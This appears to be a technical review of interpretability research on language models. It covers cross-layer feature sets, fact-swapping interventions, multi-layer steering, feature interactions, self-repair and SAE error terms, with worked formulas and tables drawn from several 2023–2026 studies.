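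The CLT also revealed features with no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of 5. These features might be real parts of the model's number processing that the earlier study missed, or side effects of the CLT.

Selecting all the features from one prompt probably made the result look more specific to 11 than it is. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might recover a cleaner circuit. Its analysis also covered only direct contributions at the last token and did not ablate the features, so it did not test the multi-step paths that attribution graphs are meant to find.

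## Finding and changing sets of features across layers

Without ablations, Goodfire's account of the 1711 prompt remains a hypothesis. A stronger test than ablation is to change a whole set of features during a run and check whether the answer changes as expected from the set's supposed meaning. For example, if a set of features from ten layers represents Nigeria, replacing the China set with it should change the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja".

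### Grouping features that fire on the same tokens

Deng and colleagues find such sets using forward passes alone, without gradients or attribution graphs. They run Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with three solved examples and an unfinished sentence, such as the one about the capital of China, and record the SAE features in the residual stream at every layer. The method then has five steps:

1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest at any token of the prompt.
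2. For each pair of kept features in adjacent layers, calculate the correlation between their strengths across the prompt's tokens, and link the two if it is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each group of features that the remaining links connect as one candidate set.
5. Ablate each candidate set and measure how much the next-token probabilities change.

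The correlation between feature i at layer ℓ and feature j at layer ℓ + 1 is

ρ(i, j) = cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) / [sd(fᵢ) · sd(fⱼ)]

with the covariance and standard deviations taken over the tokens of one prompt. For the last step, the measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ (over tokens w) P(w) · log [P(w) / P′(w)]

P is the distribution before the ablation and P′ the one after it.

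Deng and colleagues applied this to ten countries and three relations: capital, currency and main language. Each prompt gave about 70 candidate sets, of which two or three had a much larger effect than the rest. Most of these were recognisably about the country or the relation, judging by feature descriptions written by another language model, but none of the descriptions for Spain's high-impact sets mentioned Spain. For the final China set, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that appeared in the China sets for all three relations, and for the final capital set, only those that appeared for all ten countries.

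Ablating these sets changed the model's predictions as follows:

| Prompt | Before | Without the country set | Without the relation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10% | "the" 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6% |
| Currency of China | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% | Yuan 59%, Ren 14% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85% | "New" 8%, Islamabad 7% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12% |
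| Currency of Nigeria | Naira 93% | Franc 16%, Euro 9% | Naira 62%, Dollar 6% |

Without the China set, the model still names a capital or a currency, but of the wrong country, as the additive account of recall predicts when only the relation features remain. Without the capital set, the predictions are mostly still related to China. The results for currencies are weaker because "Yuan" and "Naira" remain the most likely answers without the currency set. These runs also can't show whether the two sets' contributions add, because none removes both sets.

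### From "Beijing" to "Naira"

To swap a fact, Deng and colleagues ablated the set of features that belongs to the prompt and amplified another set. They used a new prompt format, a plain question with no solved examples that asks for an answer of at most two words. The sets therefore had to work in a different context from the one they came from.

Take the question about the capital of China. One can change the country, the relation or both:

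| Ablated | Amplified | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nigeria | Abuja 87%, Nigeria 5%, Lagos 4% |
| Capital | Currency | Yuan 13%, yuan 11%, RMB 11% |
| China and capital | Nigeria and currency | Nigeria 43%, Naira 30%, naira 9% |

Changing only the country works almost perfectly. Changing only the relation also works, but the probability is spread over several names for the Chinese currency. With both changes, the model should answer "Naira", but "Nigeria" is slightly more likely than the two spellings of "Naira" combined. In the first version of the paper, "Naira" was more likely than "Nigeria", at 34% to 28%.

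A swap can still succeed if the first token is "Nigeria". The model generates up to five tokens, and the answer usually counts as correct if it contains an accepted name anywhere, so "Nigeria Naira" would pass. Of the 18 combined swaps targeting Nigeria's currency, 61% succeeded.

The overall success rates for country facts were 96% for countries, 93% for relations (92% in the first version) and 90% for both. The latest version of the paper adds two tasks. One translates 11 English words into Spanish, French or German, and the other changes eight verbs in five ways, such as giving the past tense or the first letter.

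| Task | Country or word swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 22% | 19% |

The method works much better for countries than for verbs. For verbs, combined swaps succeeded 79% of the time when the target was the first letter, but 2% of the time for synonyms and never for antonyms or the past tense. Many of the failed verb swaps produced unintelligible output. Gemma 2 2B answered all of the prompts correctly before the interventions, so the failures come from the feature sets or from how the researchers changed them.

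A few country swaps count as correct even if the intervention does nothing. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the accepted main language of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States is English. Excluding these 12 swaps from the 270 would lower the 96% by less than one percentage point.

Some results for individual countries also changed greatly between versions of the paper. In combined swaps, the success rate for producing Japan's currency fell from 72% to 22% and the rate for Russia's rose from 11% to 50%, while the average for currencies barely changed (78% and 77%). Success for a single fact seems to depend heavily on details of the procedure.

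### How strongly to amplify a set

The best steering strength α, as a share of each feature's highest recorded value, differed between countries and relations:

| α | Country swaps | Relation swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 63% |

Deng and colleagues chose the strength with the highest success rate and reported that rate, so success rates on new prompts would probably be slightly lower than 96% and 93%. The country swaps are particularly sensitive to strength, and most fail when α increases from 0.10 to 0.25.

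One possible reason is that the stream carries additions forward. Suppose the Nigeria set has ten features in ten layers, all pointing in roughly the same direction. With α = 0.10, each layer adds a tenth of a feature's highest value, so the additions total about one full highest value by the last layer, which is not a weak intervention. With α = 0.25, the total is about 2.5 times as large, far outside normal operation. Relation sets occupy fewer layers, so they may need a larger α to reach a similar total. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and later layers could also respond to the additions in ways this sum ignores.

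### What the correlation links miss

The links between features look like causal steps, but they only record that two features fire on the same tokens. In a prompt of T tokens, consider two features that are each active at exactly one token. Their correlation is

ρ = 1 if they fire at the same token

ρ = −1/(T − 1) if they fire at different tokens

The prompt about the capital of China has about 32 tokens, and "China" appears once. Any two features in adjacent layers that fire only at "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. One could represent the country and the other a name that follows "of". The China set is therefore a group of features that fire at the same position, and only the ablations show that the group matters.

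The method misses the step in which attention copies information about the subject to the last token. A China feature at "China" and a Beijing feature at the final "is" have a correlation of about −0.03, so the method never links them, even if the first causes the second. A feature that fires equally strongly at both tokens still has a correlation of only 0.70 with one that fires at "China" alone. Attribution graphs, by contrast, include links between token positions.

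Deng and colleagues found that the relation sets for language were nearly identical in the China and Nigeria prompts. This is partly expected, because the prompts have the same solved examples and differ only in the country's name. Since information moves only forwards, the activations are exactly the same at every token before that name, or about 30 of the 32 tokens. The swaps are better evidence that the sets generalise, because they use a different prompt.

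Two of the filters could remove features that matter. The method considers only the five strongest features at each token, but in Claude 3 Sonnet, features for intermediate steps, such as the Lakers, were important but not among the most active. The method also discards features that fire on more than 1% of tokens. Ablating those features made the model's text incoherent, so they clearly contribute to it, possibly in part by carrying general information about the kind of word that should come next.

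### Where the interventions act

Deng and colleagues do not state at which token positions they ablate or amplify features. This matters less for ablation, because a feature can only be removed where it is active. But the Nigeria features are normally inactive throughout a question about China, so amplifying them requires choosing where to add them.

Adding the features only at "China" would test the normal path of recall, while adding them at the last token could bypass that path. If the researchers add them at every token, they can't tell from a successful swap whether it worked through the normal path or bypassed it.

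So far, the swaps show that the sets can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses them in the same way. Repeating the swaps at one position at a time would settle this. If the normal path is responsible, adding Nigeria features at "China" should change the answer in early layers but not after the middle layers, once attention has copied the information. Adding them at the last token could still change the answer in later layers.

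### Early country sets and late relation sets

Eight of the ten country sets begin in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. The China set extends through nearly all the layers, while the Nigeria set is concentrated in the early and middle ones. All three relation sets for country facts begin at layer 14 or later. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents concrete entities before abstract relations.

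The data do not fully support that conclusion. Wang and Xu found that, in other models, activations at the relation's tokens mattered in layers 0 to 10. Both results could be right if early features represent the word "capital" where it appears, and late features represent the kind of answer the model is about to give. Deng and colleagues selected sets by their effect on the output, which probably favours the late features. An early feature for "capital" could have gone into a separate candidate set with a smaller effect.

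They also ablated the features in each set one at a time. In the relation sets for country facts, later features tended to have a larger effect on the output, but the country sets showed no consistent trend. Part of the trend for relations may arise because late features generally tend to affect the output more directly and because the residual stream grows with depth.

The trend also does not hold for every relation. Earlier features in the set mattered more for translation languages and for capitalising a verb, so researchers have to measure which layers matter separately for each relation.

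When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with transcoders instead of SAEs, language swaps succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAEs. They also had to lower the correlation cut-off to 0.7 and skip the filter for frequent features. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the strongest transcoder features without changing the output, which they attribute partly to information in the error term. Another likely reason is that transcoders describe only what MLPs add, while residual stream SAEs also capture what attention has copied. A set of SAE features can therefore control the answer even if MLPs at those layers contributed little to it.

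### Grouping features by their responses to new prompts

Correlation on one prompt can't distinguish a feature that detects the word "is" from one that prepares the answer after "is". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) separates such features by measuring their activations on more prompts. The method starts from an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B, built with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. A language model then writes four or five short prompts about the concepts involved, such as Texas or capital cities, and the method records where each feature fires most strongly.

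One feature at layer 20, for example, fires at "is" in the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the new prompts, it also fires at "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital". Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles: detecting one word, representing a broader concept, representing a relation, or promoting a particular output. Features with the same role and name form a set.

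For the Dallas prompt, this automatic method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight sets, including Texas, Austin and "say Austin". A published manual grouping has about 21 features in five sets. The automatic sets also account for more of the graph, with a completeness of 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the manual sets.

These labels depend partly on a feature's layer, so they can't serve as evidence about which layers contain which kind of feature. A feature can be labelled as promoting an output only if it is at layer 7 or later, and some features in layers 0 to 3 are labelled as word detectors just because they are early.

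### Comparing labelled sets with random ones

To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppress the sets of features for one entity and amplify those for another. In one swap, given a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, Indiana, the model outputs "St", the start of Minnesota's capital St. Paul, instead of "Indianapolis". Unlike the interventions of Lindsey and colleagues, these let attention change in response, so the result depends less on the graph's assumptions.

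Any large change can disturb a model, so the effect of a swap has to be compared with the effects of other changes. Birardi and Paulo built random sets with the same number of features at each layer as the labelled sets, drawn from outside all the relevant groups. If the random sets redirect the answer just as often, the labels contribute nothing. A second comparison adds the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, until their total influence matches that of the labelled sets.

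In the main results, the labelled method uses the best of seven variants for each swap, such as changing only the state or both the state and its capital. The random sets use the best of three attempts. Both methods also search for a suitable strength. To show how much choosing a variant for each swap helps, the fourth column below uses the single best variant for the whole domain, without searching for a better strength.

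| Domain | Swaps | Labelled, best variant per swap | Labelled, one variant for all | Random | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

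With one fixed variant, the labelled sets still do far better than the most influential features for capitals, authors and founders, but they lose this advantage for painters. Birardi and Paulo suggest that one reason for the poor results is that first names such as "Claude" have many associations besides painting.

In three of the four domains, the random sets lowered the score of the original answer more than the labelled sets did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. "Beijing" can therefore disappear after an ablation even if the removed features didn't represent China. Its replacement by "Abuja" is much better evidence that they did.

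### Input words, intermediate steps and answers

Birardi and Paulo also tested which features are worth changing. For the state capitals, their variants change the features for the city in the prompt, the state, the capital, or any combination of the three. Averaged over the four domains, changing only the features for the input word succeeded in 4.8% of swaps, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate step alone and 24.7% for the answer alone.

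Adding the input word's features to a swap often lowered the success rate. For capitals, changing the state and capital features succeeded in 43.6% of swaps, but also changing the city features reduced this to 31.5%. For books, changing the book and author features succeeded in 66.7%, and also changing the character features reduced this to 5.6%. Some of the drop may come from overshooting, because the three-part change adds more features at the same strength.

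Changing the answer's features is the least informative test of recall, because some of them may directly promote "Austin" and would raise its logit regardless of the prompt. Swaps that change only the intermediate step are better evidence that the model uses that step. These swaps succeeded in 24.1% of cases for states and 63.3% for books.

A failed swap can show what a set represents. One swap with Kansas as the target led the model to name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The Kansas set apparently represented cities in Kansas more than the link from the state to its capital.

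The poor results for input words seem to conflict with the 96% success of Deng and colleagues' country sets, most of which begin in the first layer. But the experiments used different dictionaries, and a country set can include features from many layers. The question about Dallas also needs two steps, while the question about China needs only one. Running both methods on the same prompts would show which of these differences matters.

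### Directions that cancel or reinforce each other

Changing several layers at once creates another problem, because the additions can work against each other. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 1 at layer 6 and another at layer 12. If the layers in between leave the first one in place, the length of the combined change is

‖v₁ + v₂‖ = √(2 + 2 cos(v₁, v₂))

The sum of two unit vectors has length 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. Two features can both be more active when a behaviour occurs and still point in partly opposite directions.

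Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, therefore select features whose directions are compatible. They link two features in neighbouring dictionaries if both are active above a threshold and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. For each link, they compare how often it occurs in prompts with a certain behaviour and in contrasting prompts:

score(link) = share of target prompts with the link − share of contrasting prompts with the link

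The method keeps the 30 links with the highest scores. At each layer, it averages the directions of the linked features into one vector and adds λ times that vector to the residual stream, using a negative λ to suppress the behaviour. For Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries are six layers apart, at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24.

A cosine of 0.10 is a weak requirement, since it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. The sum of two unit vectors at that angle has length 1.48, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular ones. The rule mainly excludes opposing directions and doesn't establish that the features represent the same concept.

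Saadatinia and colleagues tested the method on behaviours rather than facts, trying to reduce toxic text (on two datasets), angry text, and sycophancy (agreement with a user's stated opinion). They compared it with eight baselines, including a written instruction, vectors added at one or several layers, and SAE steering at one layer. They counted a result only if the behaviour score fell by at least 0.02 and the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value.

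CircuitSteer was the only method that met these conditions in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but it had the largest reduction in only three. A method that changes the outputs of selected attention heads had the largest reduction in four, though it failed the conditions in three others. One of CircuitSteer's eight reductions, for toxic comments in Llama 3.1 8B, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The lower perplexity limit is also very permissive, because text with a tenth of the normal perplexity is often repetitive.

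### Testing the parts of CircuitSteer

Saadatinia and colleagues also removed parts of the method while holding λ fixed for each model. The table gives the reduction in the behaviour score, with a dash where the text's perplexity fell outside the limits:

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
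| No rule about directions | — | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only opposing directions | — | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random directions instead of SAE features | — | 0.062 | — | — |
| One middle layer | — | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

They conclude that learned features, compatible directions and several layers are all necessary, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Opposing directions do worst in every column where a comparison is possible, so interference between layers seems to be a problem. But dropping the rule about directions improves the result for toxicity in Gemma, and a single layer does as well as the full method for toxicity in Llama and better for sycophancy.

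In Gemma, random directions reduced toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, so most of the full method's reduction might come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. As in the swaps between states, making an output less likely is easier than making the model produce a particular new one. A test on facts would be harder to pass by accident, because only one answer would count as correct.

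### Whether a swap needs several layers

If a concept is spread over many layers, changing a single feature might be expected to do little. Deng and colleagues compared their country and relation sets with the single best feature alone:

| Intervention | Country swaps | Relation swaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sets | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Single best feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Changing a whole set of features clearly works better than changing one, but one feature accounts for most of the success. This is consistent with features in a set partly repeating one another, and also with one early or middle feature activating the rest through later layers. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

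Birardi and Paulo similarly found that amplifying a few well-chosen features for the new answer worked nearly as well as amplifying many. They compared the automatic sets with the human grouping for Dallas by trying to redirect prompts about the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic sets succeeded for 40 states and amplified an average of 97 features per attempt, while the human sets succeeded for 38 and amplified only four. Both methods also suppressed over a thousand features for the original state.

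Choosing those features by their influence in the graph worked poorly. Amplifying the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph redirected only six states, and amplifying 200 redirected one. Keeping the features in the human sets but shuffling their labels made every swap fail. The choice of features therefore seems to matter more than the number changed.

Behavioural evidence favours intervening at several layers, though not in every case. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding vectors at several layers without any rule about directions reduced toxicity by 0.417, compared with 0.209 for one layer at the same coefficient. But using the same coefficient at several layers adds a larger total change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using more layers. Saadatinia and colleagues reached a reduction of 0.451 with CircuitSteer. In Gemma 2 2B, CircuitSteer gained little from a larger set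 of features. With 16 features it achieved about 70% of the reduction it reached with 164, and perplexity rose as the set grew.

To test whether changing a fact requires changing several layers, one could make a change of the same total size either in one layer or spread across several, choosing the best strength for each version on separate prompts. If changing several layers still worked better, they would be contributing more than repeated additions of the same direction. If changing one layer worked just as well, that change would be enough, but the model might still represent the country in other layers.

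## Why removing features can leave the answer unchanged

If a model represents China in several layers, removing the China feature from one of them may barely lower the probability of "Beijing". Removing a feature that plays no role in the answer would give the same result. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove features together as well as one at a time.

### The interaction of two features

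Let D(A) be the drop in the "Beijing" logit after removing feature A, and D(A, B) the drop after removing A and B in the same run. The interaction of the two features is

interaction(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this formula for attention heads. It also gives the change in A's effect once B is gone. Here are three pairs with invented numbers:

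| Pair | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two backups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | +2.8 |
| Conjunction | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Either backup can do nearly all the work alone, so the logit falls sharply only when both are missing. A conjunction already fails when one part is missing, so removing the other part costs nothing more. (A conjunction had a positive I in the discussion of addition. The sign is reversed here because this formula measures what the model loses, while I measured what the features add.)

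Suppose a researcher removes features one at a time and lists each one whose removal lowers the output token's logit by at least 1. The list omits both backup features, although removing them together would lower the logit by 3. It includes both features in the conjunction, and their separate drops add up to 6, twice the drop from removing them together.

A negative interaction doesn't prove a conjunction. In the first section's invented example, the China and Beijing features have an interaction of 5.0 − 2.6 − 4.0 = −1.6, because the China feature acts partly through the Beijing feature.

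Even a short prompt has too many pairs of features to test them all, and if three features back one another up, even removing two may have no visible effect. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by first removing a known group S and then testing each remaining component u. In simplified form, their measure is

growth(u) = [D(S and u) − D(S)] − D(u)

This includes every interaction between u and any part of S and needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. But the researcher has to know the group S in advance.

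### Necessary, sufficient and contributory sets

Ablation results often lead to claims that a set of features is "important", which can mean three different things:

| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The set is necessary | Remove it from a normal run | The model no longer gives the answer |
| The set is sufficient | Restore it in a run on another prompt, or remove everything else | The model gives the answer |
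| The set contributes | Remove it, and separately remove similar control features | The answer's logit falls more than with the controls |

If either of two features can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing one can leave the answer unchanged. A feature that produces the answer only in combination with another can be necessary without being sufficient. A feature that adds 0.5 to the answer's lead of 5 over other tokens contributes to the answer but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

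Most of the detailed evidence comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well, and researchers have mapped the attention heads involved.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared tests of necessity and sufficiency on 1,000 pairs of such prompts, where the second prompt in each pair used three different names. Copying head L9H9's normal output into the run on the other prompt raised the right name's lead by 2.58. Replacing the head's output in the normal run with its output from the other prompt lowered the lead by only 0.29. So L9H9 can supply much of the lead, but replacing its output has little effect when the other heads are working normally.

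How closely the two tests agree depends on the prompts. Their rankings of all heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when that prompt used three new names.

Removing everything outside a set also has a side effect, which can depend on whether the set is present, because the heads outside may behave differently once the set is gone. The known circuit for the name task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Replacing the other 118 with their outputs from the second prompt lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when it was ablated.

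### Fifteen name features in GPT-2 small

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran the same kind of test on SAE features. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the layer 9 residual stream at the last token of 2,000 name-task prompts. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when the name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

Removing one of these features at the last token lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the feature's own name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then removed several features at once:

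| Name features removed | Average lead of the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute but are not necessary, even collectively, and that the network has redundant pathways. The features clearly contribute, but the table is poor evidence of redundancy because each feature is specific to one name. Removing the features for Tom and Jane should have almost no effect on a prompt whose answer is "Mary".

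Removing the first ten features lowered the average lead by 0.39, about what one would expect without any backups. Each feature belongs to a different name, so if all 16 names are equally common, the expected drop is 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42. The model still answers correctly because losing 0.67 leaves most of a lead of 3.7. Removing the next five features had no further effect, possibly because the model compensated or because those features were weaker. A better test would remove several features for "Mary" together on prompts where "Mary" is the answer.

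The result is also weak evidence about factual recall. The prompt already contains the right name, so the model only has to choose between two names, and later heads may be able to copy the right one again from its original position. "Beijing", by contrast, has to come from the model's weights. Because the features come from a single layer, the test also can't show whether features in other layers serve as backups.

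A feature's activity was also an unreliable guide to its effect. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features still fired strongly, but the average cost of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (The 0.89 is the baseline from this experiment, which differs from the earlier 0.67.)

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model sometimes make up for some of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it as

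self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested a model on factual prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs also lowered the answer's logit less than before. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, so exposure to missing parts during training can't explain the result.

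The 2024 experiments in *Explorations of Self-Repair* removed single heads on ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. The paper attributes possibly 30% of the repair to the final normalisation. With σ for the divisor before the ablation and σ′ for the one after it, and no other response from later layers, the change is

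Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the removed head added 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which rescaling raises to 14.79, so rescaling restores 0.29 of the 0.5 lost. It restores less of the answer's lead over its closest rival, because the lead is smaller than the logit. If the lead was 5 and the head added nothing to the rival, rescaling restores only 0.09, and the lead falls by 0.41.

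A single attention head can also compensate for a blocked token, because its attention weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both contain information about China and have weights of 0.45 each, while the other tokens share 0.10. Blocking one of the two raises the other's weight to 0.82, so the head's total weight on China falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. Blocking both reduces it to zero. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, between attention scores in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. A gradient corrected for self-repair came closer to the effect of joint ablation than the sum of the effects of separate ablations did.

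Gong and colleagues tested whether the increase in other heads' contributions preserves the answer. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the last token, and Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads lowered the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing them separately. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

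Their growth measure was also good at identifying these backups. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the growth measure's figure dropped to about 40%. The measure also seems less useful elsewhere, since its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12 across twelve tests on several kinds of head.

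A model may also have no backup circuit, or one too spread out to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that represents whether something is alive, then using the same method to search for a second one. The search found no strong, compact replacement, though the paper notes that it could have missed a larger or more diffuse one.

### Backups that were already active

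A transformer uses the same weights in every run and has no separate mechanism for detecting an ablation, so a later component's output changes only if its input does. Studies of supposed backup components should therefore check what each one was doing before the ablation.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backup heads had nearly the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, with a change of at most 0.02. These heads were already helping to produce the answer, so they can preserve it without repairing anything. Other heads did change:

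| Head | Drop in lead without it, main heads present | Drop in lead without it, main heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H2 contributed almost nothing in the normal run and became useful after the main heads were ablated. L11H2, another of the eight backup heads, and L10H7, which is known to suppress the correct name, both worked against the answer in the normal run but supported it after the ablation. All three rows have a positive interaction, although only L10H2 behaves like a typical backup.

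Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from connections that are already active. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether factual statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference in output between the two answers.

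They then changed these neurons gradually and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. The strength λ is 1 when the neurons have their normal values, 0 halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and −1 when they have the partner's values. If a backup switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions were close to a straight line:

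contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here own is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the strength of its connection to the changed neurons. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the normal run, 1 at the midpoint and 3 when the neurons have the partner's values. Weakening the early neurons therefore makes the component's contribution less negative and then positive.

Of the 81 later components that the changed neurons could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These numbers don't measure how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues selected only ones whose output directions favoured or opposed words related to truth.

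Lines fitted at three strengths predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these components within the normal range, though other smooth curves might fit too. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair measured, far below the 30% a 2024 study suggested. The studies used different tasks and ablations, so both figures could be right. Judging whether "The capital of China is Beijing" is true may work differently from producing "Beijing", so the result doesn't establish how backups behave in factual recall.

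### Setting a value to zero can strengthen a signal

Ahmad and colleagues also show that ablations can be much stronger or weaker than researchers intend. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, favours neither answer. Setting the neuron to a value v gives

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own value. For the true statement, Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −1.5. This goes past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and λ is +1.5, so zero makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. The same ablation reverses the signal on one prompt and strengthens it on the other.

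Using the neuron's average value can avoid this on average but not on every prompt. For example, if the two values are 3.1 and 2.9 and the overall average is 2.5, λ is −5 for the statement with the higher value. Using a value from another prompt has a similar problem, because its strength depends on which prompt supplied it.

An SAE feature is normally zero, but removing many features at once can still produce a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. If removing them together has a large effect, the features may back each other up, or the later layers may not work normally on the unusual vector. Removing the same number of other features, with similar strengths and at the same layers and positions, helps distinguish these explanations. If that has just as large an effect, there is little reason to call the original features backups.

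### Information left in the error terms

An answer can also survive without a separate backup component if the ablation removed only part of the information. The rest may remain in other features or in the SAE's error term, as it probably did when Cho and colleagues could still read a feature's word after removing the feature.

Error terms can contain information that a task needs. In a grammar test on Gemma 2 2B, the model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb such as "go". Researchers can score an altered run as

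F = (m − m₀) / (m_normal − m₀)

where m is the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, and m₀ is the lead when every feature and error term has its average value. Replacing the error terms at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced F from 1 to 0.13. Setting about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 back to their normal values raised it to roughly 0.75–0.85. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

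The recovery suggests that much of the error terms' effect passes through this narrow group of features. The earlier errors might contain steps towards those features that the SAEs failed to represent, or complete features that the SAEs missed. Removing the errors could also produce vectors so unusual that later MLPs stop working properly. This last explanation is probably incomplete, because inserting error terms from sentences with the other verb form made that form more likely, which suggests that the errors contain specific information about the sentence.

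Replacing error terms throughout layers 11 to 18 reduced F to about 0.3, while replacing them in only a few neighbouring early or middle layers did much less damage. Error terms in different layers may partly compensate for one another, or several small losses may add up. The test used only sentences where the right form led by more than 4, about a third of the original set, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model was uncertain.

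### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

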